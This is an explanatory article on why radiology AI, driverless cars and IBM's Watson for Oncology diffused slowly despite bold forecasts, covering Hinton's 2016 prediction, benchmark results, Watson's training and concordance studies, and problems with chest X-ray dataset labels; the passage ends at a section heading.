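# Radiology, self-driving cars and Watson Health: why impressive AI was slow to reach wide use

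## What was predicted, and where the three technologies stand

Between about 2011 and 2019, prominent computer scientists and large companies forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon do work that had always required trained people. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, expected software to outperform radiologists, the physicians who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. Google, Tesla and several carmakers gave dates by which cars would drive themselves. IBM proposed that Watson, a computer that had just won a television quiz, would help doctors choose treatments, especially for cancer. Each forecast was based on a real achievement in a test or demonstration. In late 2026, radiologists are in short supply, driverless cars carry passengers in a limited number of cities, and IBM has long since sold its health business.

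Four terms help distinguish a good test result from everyday use. *Capability* is what a system can do under stated test conditions. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score and compare systems, and it measures only capability. *Deployment* is routine use on real cases, where mistakes have consequences. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through the organisations and people that could use it. A hospital that runs a scan-reading program every day has deployed it, but if few other hospitals do the same, diffusion stays low however well the program scores.

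### How the systems work

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. Since about 2012, most have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To build one for lung scans, developers collect thousands of scans that doctors have already labelled "nodule" or "no nodule". The network turns the pixels of each scan into a score between 0 and 1. A training procedure compares the score with the doctor's label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the scores usually match the labels on new scans too, provided the new scans resemble the old ones. Developers don't write a rule for what a nodule looks like. This way of building software is called deep learning.

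Doctors judge a diagnostic test by its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 10 of them have cancer. A program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 of the 10, but also 99 of the 990 healthy people, so only one flag in twelve is correct. Developers can increase either measure by changing the score at which the program flags a scan, but this lowers the other. Researchers often use a single figure, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, and it is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test.

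A driverless car has to do three jobs many times a second: sense what is around it, predict where each pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle will be a few seconds later, and plan a path and speed, then steer and brake accordingly. Google's early cars sensed their surroundings with video cameras, radar, lasers and a database of information from manually driven cars, according to Claims Journal's *California Governor Gives Green Light to Driverless Cars* (2012). If software can't interpret a scan, the scan can wait for a doctor, but a car in moving traffic can't wait for help, because even stopping can be dangerous.

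A language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces whole passages by predicting repeatedly, and with further training it becomes a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions. Many of these models now accept pictures too, so researchers have begun to test them on X-rays. The quiz-show version of Watson worked differently, searching a store of documents for candidate answers and ranking them by the evidence it found.

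### Promises about Watson and about cars

In February 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most celebrated champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The next day IBM announced that it would adapt the technology for medicine with Nuance, a speech-recognition company, and that it expected the first commercial products in 18 to 24 months. In 2012 IBM began work with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, on a tool to recommend treatments. The idea was appealing because no oncologist can read everything published in the field, but a computer can store it. However, Watson had won by answering questions with short, known answers, which did not show whether it could help choose between two courses of chemotherapy, where there is often no such answer.

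The promises about cars were easier to check because most of them included a year. On 25 September 2012 California's governor, Jerry Brown, signed a law on driverless cars at Google's headquarters. He had arrived in a self-driving Prius with a Google engineer, Chris Urmson, in the driver's seat. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience that the years until people could experience the technology could be counted "on one hand", as Mountain View Voice (2012) reported. He said Google employees would test the cars within a year and the general public would get them several years later. By Google's own count, its fleet of a dozen vehicles had driven themselves more than 300,000 miles without an accident, according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012), about as far as two dozen ordinary American motorists together drive in a year.

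Three years later Urmson, by then director of the project, was more exact. Fortune (2015) reported that Urmson, asked when people might be able to buy such a car, indicated about four years and said of a 12-year-old son, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." Californians can get a licence at 16, so the deadline was 2019. According to the same article, most car executives at the time thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away. Their forecast proved more accurate, but some of their own companies promised cars sooner. Nissan had already promised to sell autonomous cars by 2020. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in volume production for ride-hailing by 2021. General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019.

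Elon Musk of Tesla made more such forecasts than anyone. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis (driverless cars for hire) would be on the road in 2020, but neither happened.

Brin's promise is the only one of these that came true, and only on a generous reading of "experience", a looser word than Urmson's "buy". From 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, gave rides to selected members of the public around Phoenix, Arizona, with an employee at the wheel. In 2020, eight years after Brin spoke, it opened a service there to the general public without an employee at the wheel.

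### Hinton's forecast, taken apart

In 2016, Hinton said at a Toronto conference, named by Data Skeptic as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, "People should stop training radiologists now." Hinton called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because, in DOTmed's fuller version of the remarks, software would be able to get far more experience. Hinton added that it might take ten years, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already", as a trainee radiologist quoted the remark in *The New Republic* in 2024. Hinton repeated both estimates to Mukherjee (2017) in the *New Yorker* article *AI versus MD*.

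Retellings often leave out the forecast's longer time limit. A *New York Times* article of May 2025, reprinted in The Star as *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, opens with only the five-year limit. The omission matters a good deal when judging the forecast, because the longer limit did not run out until late 2026.

Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls extraordinary confidence on stage and no objection from Richard Sutton or Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers who sat beside Hinton. Gans also found the argument compelling at the time. He now separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription. The prediction that software would perform the diagnostic task without human help was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice to stop training radiologists depended on much that was outside it. The date Hinton gave is a third claim, and the three claims deserve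 different verdicts.

The best evidence for the claim that software would read images better than radiologists is very recent. On 18 September 2026, researchers from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital of Zhejiang University published DAMO RADAR in *Science*, a single model that checks CT scans for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. Its average AUC was 0.913 across nearly 40,000 real-world examinations, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report. The team also gave the scans of 300 patients to 26 radiologists from 14 institutions. On average, the model did better than 23 of them, including 8 of the 11 senior radiologists. The other three senior radiologists narrowly beat it.

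Hinton's reasoning about experience holds up rather well here. *RADAR*, the developers' own summary, puts the training set at more than 400,000 CT examinations. The model learned directly from radiologists' reports on those scans, so nobody had to mark the images by hand. That removed an obstacle that had looked serious only a year earlier. In 2025 Gans, drawing on an essay by Deena Mousa, wrote that most radiology models answered one question about one kind of image, and that most questions lacked enough well-labelled images to train on. Gans also described a system that could diagnose a scan without a prompt about what to look for as "far, far away", but one that could do this for the abdomen appeared about a year later.

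AI has done less well on other tests. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested general-purpose chatbots on 50 hard cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% of them correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%. The second version, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, has 200 cases and a different scoring rule. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, though, Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

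The gap in raw accuracy nearly closed in about a year, and newer models have come out since. Most of the remaining gap was in abstaining when appropriate. Models built for medicine did worse than general ones because they attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

RADAR's result is limited evidence against this, because it comes from the developers' own comparison, on one kind of scan of one part of the body. The radiologists also had only the images, whereas in practice they would usually know the patient's complaint, history and laboratory results. A narrower system, for prostate MRI, has done well in external validation, meaning a test on data from places that supplied none of its training data. It reached an AUC of 89%, according to Hall (2026) in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist*. Overall, Hinton's first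 claim looks right for a growing list of image types under test conditions, but looks unproven for the full range of images a radiologist reads in a week.

Hinton's timing was less accurate. His five-year forecast, made in 2016, ran out in 2021, when nothing like RADAR existed. The ten-year version was closer than its reputation suggests. One commenter in a forum thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, took it to mean that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, legal requirements aside. On that reading the forecast failed, but if it meant only that software would do better on images, it came true for abdominal CT about two months before the deadline. Hinton never said which test "better" referred to, so the forecast can be counted as partly right.

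A common explanation for the error, that the forecasters did not know the job, accounts for their advice better than for their timing. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, says that they understood computer vision but not really radiology. But the radiologist Keith Dreyer also expected too much too early, although he was roughly right about the software's role. RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) reports that he urged colleagues to ask for AI that would augment their work, and that he expected it "soon" to help produce a precision report for all body parts and all examinations.

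The advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. An economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that there is still a shortage. One reason is that radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to a figure Gans cites. *Prediction Machines*, the 2018 book Gans wrote with Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, listed the work that would remain for people: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling them. The book left open whether radiologists would do this work.

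Because training takes so long, the advice was riskier than the prediction behind it. After college, an American radiologist spends four years in medical school, one in a preliminary post, four in radiology residency and one or two in a fellowship, according to the trainee in The New Republic. Somebody who entered medical school in 2016 would therefore reach independent practice around the time Hinton's longer deadline expired. If the prediction was sound, the advice had some logic, because new students would have qualified for a job that no longer existed. But following it would have done lasting damage, because a hospital system that stops training specialists needs a decade to replace them. The trainee knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such forecasts.

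### Hinton's reply

Hinton has revised his forecast more than once. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he said deep learning would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* reports that in May 2025 he told the *New York Times* his 2016 statement was too broad and that he had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a radiologist and AI together to interpret most images.

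Hinton was blunter a year later. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called the forecast "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons. First, demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper reading leads to more scans. Second, his picture of the profession came from a single former student, who did not much like people and had become a radiologist who only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to do nearly all the reading eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases.

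The defence that Hinton's forecast concerned only images fits the first of his three claims. But it doesn't justify the third, because it would make no sense to close a ten-year training route based on a forecast about a third of the work. The claim that he was "wrong on timing, not direction" is also hard to test against evidence without a date. The trainee in The New Republic fairly complains that such predictions can always be updated. However, evidence since 2025 has quickly become more favourable to Hinton's forecast about image reading.

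### The state of things in late 2026

Radiologists use a great deal of AI. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that current tools can detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and that some draft preliminary interpretations. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models in its radiology department, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Yet in November 2026 radiologists were still in demand, and health systems struggled to staff the imaging teams around them, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

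Waymo and Tesla sell driverless rides in parts of the United States. Tesla's service is driverless in five cities in Texas and three in Florida, but uses a human supervisor in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software Tesla sells to private owners still requires the driver to watch the road. Ford and General Motors have closed or stopped funding their robotaxi ventures. IBM agreed in 2022 to sell the main assets of Watson Health to an investment firm, which renamed the business Merative.

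| Technology | The promise | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads scans | Better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Near or above specialist level on some tests; in wide use as an aid, while radiologists remain in short supply |
| Driverless cars | On sale or in mass service between about 2017 and 2021 | Paid rides without a driver in a limited set of cities |
| Watson in medicine | Commercial products by about 2013, then advice on cancer treatment | IBM has left the business; the cancer adviser is off the market |

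## Why Watson for Oncology failed

Watson for Oncology is the only one of the three technologies that is no longer on the market. IBM sold it before anyone had shown that it helped patients, and many of the doctors who tried it found little use for it. The evidence points to these problems rather than to hospitals being slow to adopt good software. Accounts of the failure often confuse Watson for Oncology, which IBM built with Memorial Sloan Kettering and sold around the world, with the Oncology Expert Advisor, which IBM built with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and which never reached routine care.

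### From quiz clues to cancer patients

In *Jeopardy!*, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, the host gives an answer and contestants must supply the question, which in practice means naming whatever the clue describes. Given a clue such as "His book of 1543 put the Sun at the centre of the heavens", Watson first worked out what sort of thing the clue asked for, here a man who wrote a book. It then searched its stored text for a long list of candidates, which might include Copernicus, Galileo and Kepler. It looked for passages supporting each candidate, and many small scoring programs rated the fit, for instance by whether the dates matched and how much of the clue's wording appeared near the name. A last step combined the ratings into an estimate of how likely each candidate was to be right, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if the best estimate was high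 enough. IBM's engineers tuned that last step on thousands of old clues with known answers.

*What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that David Ferrucci, the scientist who led the Watson project, warned business colleagues that the machine only matched word patterns to predict trivia answers and might well fail a second-grade reading test. Martin Kohn, then chief medical scientist at IBM Research, suggested starting in medicine with something small, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, but he said he was told he didn't understand.

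Kohn's example was a good one, because a drug reaction either happens or doesn't, so researchers can check the predictions. They can't check a choice of cancer treatment the same way, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on a different treatment. Clinical trials partly solve this by comparing groups of patients, but they cover only some situations. After a first treatment fails, there is often little evidence, and good doctors disagree about what to try next.

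Medical records are also harder to parse than the clean sentences of quiz clues, because they are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. And in oncology the accepted answer changes. Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, told the medical news site STAT that one conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. STAT interviewed him for a 2017 investigation that Scientific American also published, as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

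The mismatch appeared early at the University of North Carolina, another of IBM's partners. Oncologists there had watched the quiz show and expected Watson to simply give them answers, while IBM's staff struggled with gaps in the hospital's genetic data. According to Lohr, the two sides misunderstood each other for about a year. They eventually settled on a task that suited Watson better, searching thousands of papers for mentions of the mutations in a patient's tumour. The search sometimes found a treatment the doctors had missed, and it became a separate product, Watson for Genomics.

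### Four years and $62 million at MD Anderson

MD Anderson began its project in 2012 to build a bedside tool that would read a patient's electronic record alongside the medical literature, recommend treatment and find suitable clinical trials. By the time IBM withdrew in September 2016, the hospital had spent $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). Ars Technica, citing an audit by the University of Texas System, reported that about $39 million went to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consultancy PwC. PwC, which received more than a third of the money, was supposed to write a business plan for any resulting products, but the tool did not yet work.

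The project kept changing its target. According to a Forbes account quoted by Best Practice AI, it started with one type of leukemia, moved to another and then to lung cancer, and never ran the planned pilots at two other hospitals. The first target was an odd choice. *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, Dinsmore's commentary on the audit, identifies it as a lower-risk form of myelodysplastic syndrome, a disease with only about 300 cases a year at MD Anderson. Eighteen months into the project, the team asked the university's regents for another $14 million to add five more types of leukemia.

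The internal pilots for leukemia and lung cancer had run on the hospital's records software, ClinicStation. MD Anderson then replaced ClinicStation with software from Epic, and nobody updated the Advisor to work with it. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the auditors' key passage, which includes a clause from the IBM agreement then in force. The clause described the Advisor as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited doctors from treating patients with it, except to test it.

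Most of the audit concerned money and procedure. The auditors found that MD Anderson had awarded most of the contracts without competition and had paid invoices whether or not it had received the services. Some fees fell just below the amount that required the regents' approval. The hospital had also spent donations it had not received, which left a deficit of $11.59 million. Lynda Chin, who led the project, had not taken it through the hospital's normal approval process for IT projects. Chin replied that it was a research project, not an IT project, and questioned the auditors' objectivity.

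It is unclear whether the software or the management was to blame. The auditors had assessed procurement, not the value of the system, as IBM pointed out. Engadget (2017) also said the technology wasn't necessarily at fault. A leukemia specialist at the hospital told the *Washington Post* in 2015 that Watson's ability to pull together a patient's history was "amazing", and staff told the auditors that the lung cancer pilot had reached an accuracy near 90%.

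But Chin, who had more reason than most to defend the system, described problems that better bookkeeping would not have solved. Chin told STAT that teaching a machine to read a medical record was much harder than anyone had thought. The "showstopper" was a lack of data, because even 10,000 lung cancer patients are too few to show which subgroups respond to which drug, and no network of hospitals was supplying more. Dinsmore doubts this account, arguing that a team that could not handle messy records would not have asked to take on five more diseases. That inference seems weak, because a team with a $50 million pledge from a donor may well ask for more scope before it has solved its first problem. Dinsmore's stronger point is that MD Anderson knew from the start how many patients it had.

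### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

IBM's work with Memorial Sloan Kettering produced a commercial product, Watson for Oncology. A couple of dozen doctors at that one hospital taught it which treatments they would choose, but IBM's marketing implied that it had learned from the records of thousands of patients.

STAT's reporters watched a training session on bladder cancer attended by five IBM engineers and three oncologists: a surgeon, a radiation specialist and a specialist in drug treatment. For each clinical situation, the group decided whether Watson should classify each possible treatment as green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended). One situation was a cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The group then considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation,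 but there was little evidence for that either. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," the radiation specialist said, but the group still had to choose a colour.

Doctors and engineers made up many of the patients used to train Watson, to represent the kinds of people the hospital treats. IBM called these cases "synthetic". According to internal slides described in STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), the number of training cases by July 2017 ranged from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. The slides also noted that nobody had taken statistical advice on how many cases were enough, and that only one or two doctors had trained the system for each cancer.

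Memorial Sloan Kettering had a reasonable argument for training Watson on invented cases. It had started with historical cases in 2014, but those reflected old standards of care, and the standards were changing quickly. Invented cases could also cover treatments that few of its own patients had received. But real records would not have fixed the deeper problem, which was that Watson never learned from whether patients lived or died. Scientific American reports that the later stages of the bladder cancer training were to include real patients, but only to reinforce the doctors' preferences.

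At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details into Watson for Oncology. Linking the program to a hospital's electronic records would have saved this typing, but it was expensive. When the nurse clicked "Ask Watson", the program returned a colour-coded list of treatments with journal articles attached. For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, it recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen. One of them said the articles made him more confident, but he had learned nothing new from them. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

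Watson for Oncology's advice came from the training doctors had given it, and a search then found articles to accompany that advice. The articles were therefore less closely connected to the advice than a user might suppose, whereas on the quiz show Watson had drawn its answers from the evidence it found. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a type of drug he normally used only when it had. Watson supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and Kang had no way to find out why.

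Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, was open about building his hospital's judgement into Watson. He called it "a very unapologetic bias" and thought it the next best thing to trial evidence. A famous cancer hospital can reasonably rely on its own judgement for its own patients, but that judgement is less useful to hospitals elsewhere. Hospitals in Thailand added local guidelines to the program, and their oncologists then complained that its advice repeated what they had just added.

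### What agreement with doctors measures

Nearly all the research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched that of a panel of doctors. The typical study took the records of patients whom a hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss each case together, had already assessed. Researchers entered the same patients into Watson and counted the matches. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found 26 such studies. These are some of the larger ones:

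| Country | Cancer | Patients | Doctors' choice was "recommended" or "for consideration" | Doctors' choice was "recommended" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 93% | 62% |
| South Korea | Colon | 656 | 65.8% | 48.9% |
| South Korea | Stomach | 322 | 87.0% | 73.0% |
| China | Breast | 1,301 | 69.4% | 25.1% |
| China | Lung | 310 | 85.2% | 34.5% |
| China | Stomach | 235 | 54.5% | 43% |

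Smaller studies varied even more. A South Korean study found agreement in only 23.2% of 95 breast cancer cases. In one Chinese study, agreement ranged from 11.9% for stomach cancer to 95.8% for ovarian cancer, though there were only 42 stomach cancer patients and 24 ovarian cancer patients. An unpublished Danish study found about 33% agreement, and the hospital dropped Watson.

If a match with one of Watson's orange ("for consideration") options counts as agreement, the doctors' choice only has to be something Watson had not ruled out. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine earlier studies and reported overall agreement of 81.5% when orange matches were counted. For the 1,738 patients with complete data, agreement was 84% with the orange options and 55% without them.

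Local circumstances also greatly affected how often doctors and Watson agreed. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that agreement on lung cancer at one Chinese hospital would have risen from 65.8% to 93.2% if Watson had listed two drugs that are common in China. When South Korea's insurance system began to pay for newer biological drugs for colon cancer, doctors there switched to them while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy. Among patients whose cancer had spread, agreement was 64.2% for cases before the change and 20.3% afterwards. The higher earlier figure is hardly evidence of better advice, because Korean doctors had less access to the newer drugs at the time.

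Even perfect concordance would not show that Watson helped anyone, because patients would get the treatment their doctors would have chosen anyway. When Watson and the doctors disagree, a concordance study records a mismatch without showing who was right. Zhou and colleagues describe such a disagreement over a patient with both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard combination of chemotherapy and radiation, but the doctors treated the infection first because they feared that Watson's recommendation would spread the tuberculosis and cause a rapid death.

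A few researchers did look at survival. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, studied the 235 Chinese stomach cancer patients in the table. Those whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for 30.0 months on average, and the others for 16.4. Watson's advice may not explain the gap, because doctors depart from standard treatment most often when a patient is very ill or frail, and such patients die sooner whatever they receive. Wu and colleagues raise the same problem with a study of colorectal cancer, in which advanced disease was associated with both less agreement and shorter survival. Statistical adjustment can correct for some of these differences between patients, but not for what a doctor noticed and never wrote down. A randomised trial, in which chance decides whose doctors see Watson's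 advice, would have settled the matter. By September 2017 IBM had run none, and the law in the United States and South Korea did not require one.

Watson may still have had more modest benefits. One small Chinese study found that it took about 7 minutes per case, while the doctors' meeting took about 15. An oncologist in India said that for every case his tumour board could discuss, there were five it could not. Watson also changed the minds of doctors working outside their own field. In an American study of 88 breast cancer cases, breast specialists agreed with Watson 80.8% of the time whether or not they had seen its advice. Among oncologists who specialised in blood cancers, agreement rose from 60.7% to 88.5% after they saw the advice.

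Whether that was an improvement depends on how good the advice was. The same is true of what may be the best case for the product, a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, where doctors followed Watson nearly 100% of the time. Advice from Memorial Sloan Kettering may well have been better than what those patients would otherwise have had, but nobody at the hospital was equipped to notice a bad recommendation.

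### IBM's internal slides

Watson for Oncology made some bad recommendations. In June and July 2017 Andrew Norden, an oncologist and the deputy health chief of IBM Watson Health, gave two presentations that listed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" identified by IBM's own medical specialists and its customers. The presentations circulated widely among the division's managers, and STAT obtained parts of them a year later. A doctor at Jupiter, a hospital that was helping to promote the product, had told IBM that the hospital bought it for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases.

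In the best-known example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label carries the strongest type of American safety warning against giving it to patients who are bleeding seriously. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the case came from system testing and that no real patient had received the advice.

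STAT reported that the slides contained no mention of harm. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, went further than this evidence and wrote that no patients came to harm. Few oncologists would have acted on the bevacizumab advice, so harm in hospitals with specialists was probably rare. But checking whether patients were harmed would have required following them over time, and IBM had not completed any study of the program's effect on patients when Norden gave the presentations.

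Norden was also blunt about the research. According to the slides, the design of IBM's concordance studies "makes negative findings unlikely", and the system as it stood was unlikely to improve costs, quality of care or compliance with guidelines. The slides described a rigorous study at that point as "a very high-risk endeavor" that would be embarrassing at best and seriously damaging to the business at worst. But when asked publicly whether IBM should have run a trial before selling Watson, Norden compared it to a parachute, which nobody tests in a randomised trial because its value is obvious. The comparison fails because parachutes visibly work, whereas Norden's colleagues were telling him in private that Watson was "very limited".

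### IBM's defence, and the sale

IBM answered its critics mostly with numbers. The first was 90% accuracy in lung cancer, which the company cited as a success for Watson after the Texas audit. This figure has no bearing on Watson for Oncology because it comes from MD Anderson's internal pilot of the Oncology Expert Advisor. Accuracy there was presumably measured against the hospital's own specialists.

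The other two came from John Kelly, a senior vice president, in an August 2018 article, Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*. Kelly wrote that 230 hospitals and health organisations were using Watson and that it had reached 84,000 patients, nearly double the number six months earlier. IBM had given STAT the same figure of 230 for Watson for Oncology alone, but Kelly's count also included two other products, one for genomics and one that matched patients to clinical trials. Both figures measure use and are compatible with the *Wall Street Journal*'s finding, summarised by DOTmed, that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects. Kelly's better evidence was a University of North Carolina study in which the genomics product found new mutations that doctors could act on in 32% of patients.

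IBM discontinued both Watson for Oncology and Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020. By then it had spent more than $4 billion buying companies that held medical records, billing data and scans, and these became the part of the business worth selling. In January 2022 IBM sold it to the investment firm Francisco Partners for an undisclosed price. The assets sold were mainly health data sets, analytics and imaging software (Pennic, 2022, in *M&A*). Now called Merative, the business has six product families, according to Francisco Partners, and none is a cancer treatment adviser. In September 2025 its Truven division bought Springbuk, which analyses health costs for employers, according to Holland & Knight (2025), the law firm that advised Springbuk.

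### Sales ahead of capability

Hospitals deployed Watson for Oncology quickly, before there was much evidence that it worked. More than 50 had agreements to use it by September 2017, when it covered only a handful of cancers and all but one of the studies of it came from a paying customer or had IBM staff as authors. People often explain the slow spread of AI the other way round, saying that the software works in tests but organisations take years to put it to use. That describes some radiology software fairly well.

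The usual explanation has some merit even here. Incompatible records software stopped the pilots at MD Anderson, and it would have stopped a better program too. Drug prices and local guidelines would also hinder any adviser trained in New York. Shane Greenstein, who co-wrote a Harvard Business School case study of the MD Anderson project, blamed the decision to pursue the hardest possible goal with an immature technology. That is a criticism of both the technology and the people who chose the goal.

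These obstacles don't explain why oncologists learned so little from the program even when it was running and their patients' details were already entered. Watson for Oncology could match common cases to standard treatments, but much simpler software can do that too. Wu and colleagues also reviewed programs that follow published guidelines like a flow chart. One of them, EasyOncology, agreed with German doctors in 99% of 1,873 prostate cancer cases. Another, OncoDoc2, went into use at breast cancer meetings in France, where the share of decisions that followed the guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4%. The French result doesn't prove that patients lived longer, but it compares doctors' decisions before and after they had the tool, which a concordance study doesn't do.

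IBM had advertised far more than this, a machine that would find new approaches to cancer in data too large for any doctor to read. No test had shown that Watson could do that, and once hospitals were paying, as Norden's slides showed, the company had a strong reason not to test whether it could.

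## Why radiology software did worse in hospitals than on tests

There were published test scores for radiology software, unlike for Watson for Oncology, and some were better than radiologists' scores. Writers still cite CheXNet, a 2017 program for chest X-rays, as proof that AI can outperform radiologists. But programs often did worse on scans from hospitals that had supplied none of their training data. Some of the causes were in the software and others in the tests.

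### CheXNet and its labels

In *CheXNet* (2017), Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues took a 121-layer network already trained to classify everyday photographs and trained it further on ChestX-ray14, a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each image was labeled for up to 14 conditions, including pneumonia. The researchers shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels, which left far less detail than a radiologist sees, and the network estimated the probability of pneumonia in each one.

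Four Stanford radiologists, with 4 to 28 years of experience, then labelled 420 images that the network had not seen. No laboratory test or later scan confirmed which of these patients had pneumonia, so the researchers treated each reader's labels in turn as the correct answer and scored the others against them, with CheXNet counting as a fifth reader. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of the share of a reader's positive calls that are correct and the share of positive cases that the reader finds. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387, though the best radiologist scored higher than CheXNet, at 0.442.

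All of these scores are low. If two radiologists each mark 50 X-rays as pneumonia and agree on 20 of them, the F1 score between them is 0.4. CheXNet agreed with the four doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with the other readers. A program that has learned from the reports of many doctors may give answers near the middle of professional opinion, which would raise its score without making it right more often. The size of CheXNet's advantage was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.084.

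The CheXNet paper acknowledged that its radiologists saw only a front view, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view, and that they knew nothing about the patients' symptoms. Later descriptions were less careful. Mousa's otherwise sceptical essay, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, opens by crediting CheXNet with greater accuracy than a panel of board-certified radiologists. The Stanford group's follow-up, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018), was more modest. It used the majority vote of three specialist chest radiologists as the correct answer. A new version of the program reached the level of other radiologists on 11 of 14 conditions, including pneumonia, and fell short on three.

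The labels in ChestX-ray14 were a bigger problem. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had looked at the images to produce them. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner examined the images for *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) and found that the labels often didn't match them. Reports are an unreliable source of labels because a doctor writes them to answer a colleague's question, and may leave out a pneumonia that everyone on the ward already knows about. Radiologists also use terms loosely. They may call a shadow "infiltration" if they know nothing else about the patient, but call the same shadow "pneumonia" if the patient has a fever and a cough.

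CheXNet's 420 test images did not have this problem because the four radiologists had labelled them from scratch. But the network was trained on the extracted labels, and the paper's record scores for all 14 conditions were also measured against those labels.

Even a correct label can mislead if it covers different kinds of patient, a problem that Oakden-Rayner calls hidden stratification. Pneumothorax, for example, is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it by inserting a tube. Many of the NIH X-rays with this label show patients who already have the tube. A program can score well on these X-rays by detecting the tube, then miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who need the diagnosis.

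### X-rays from another hospital

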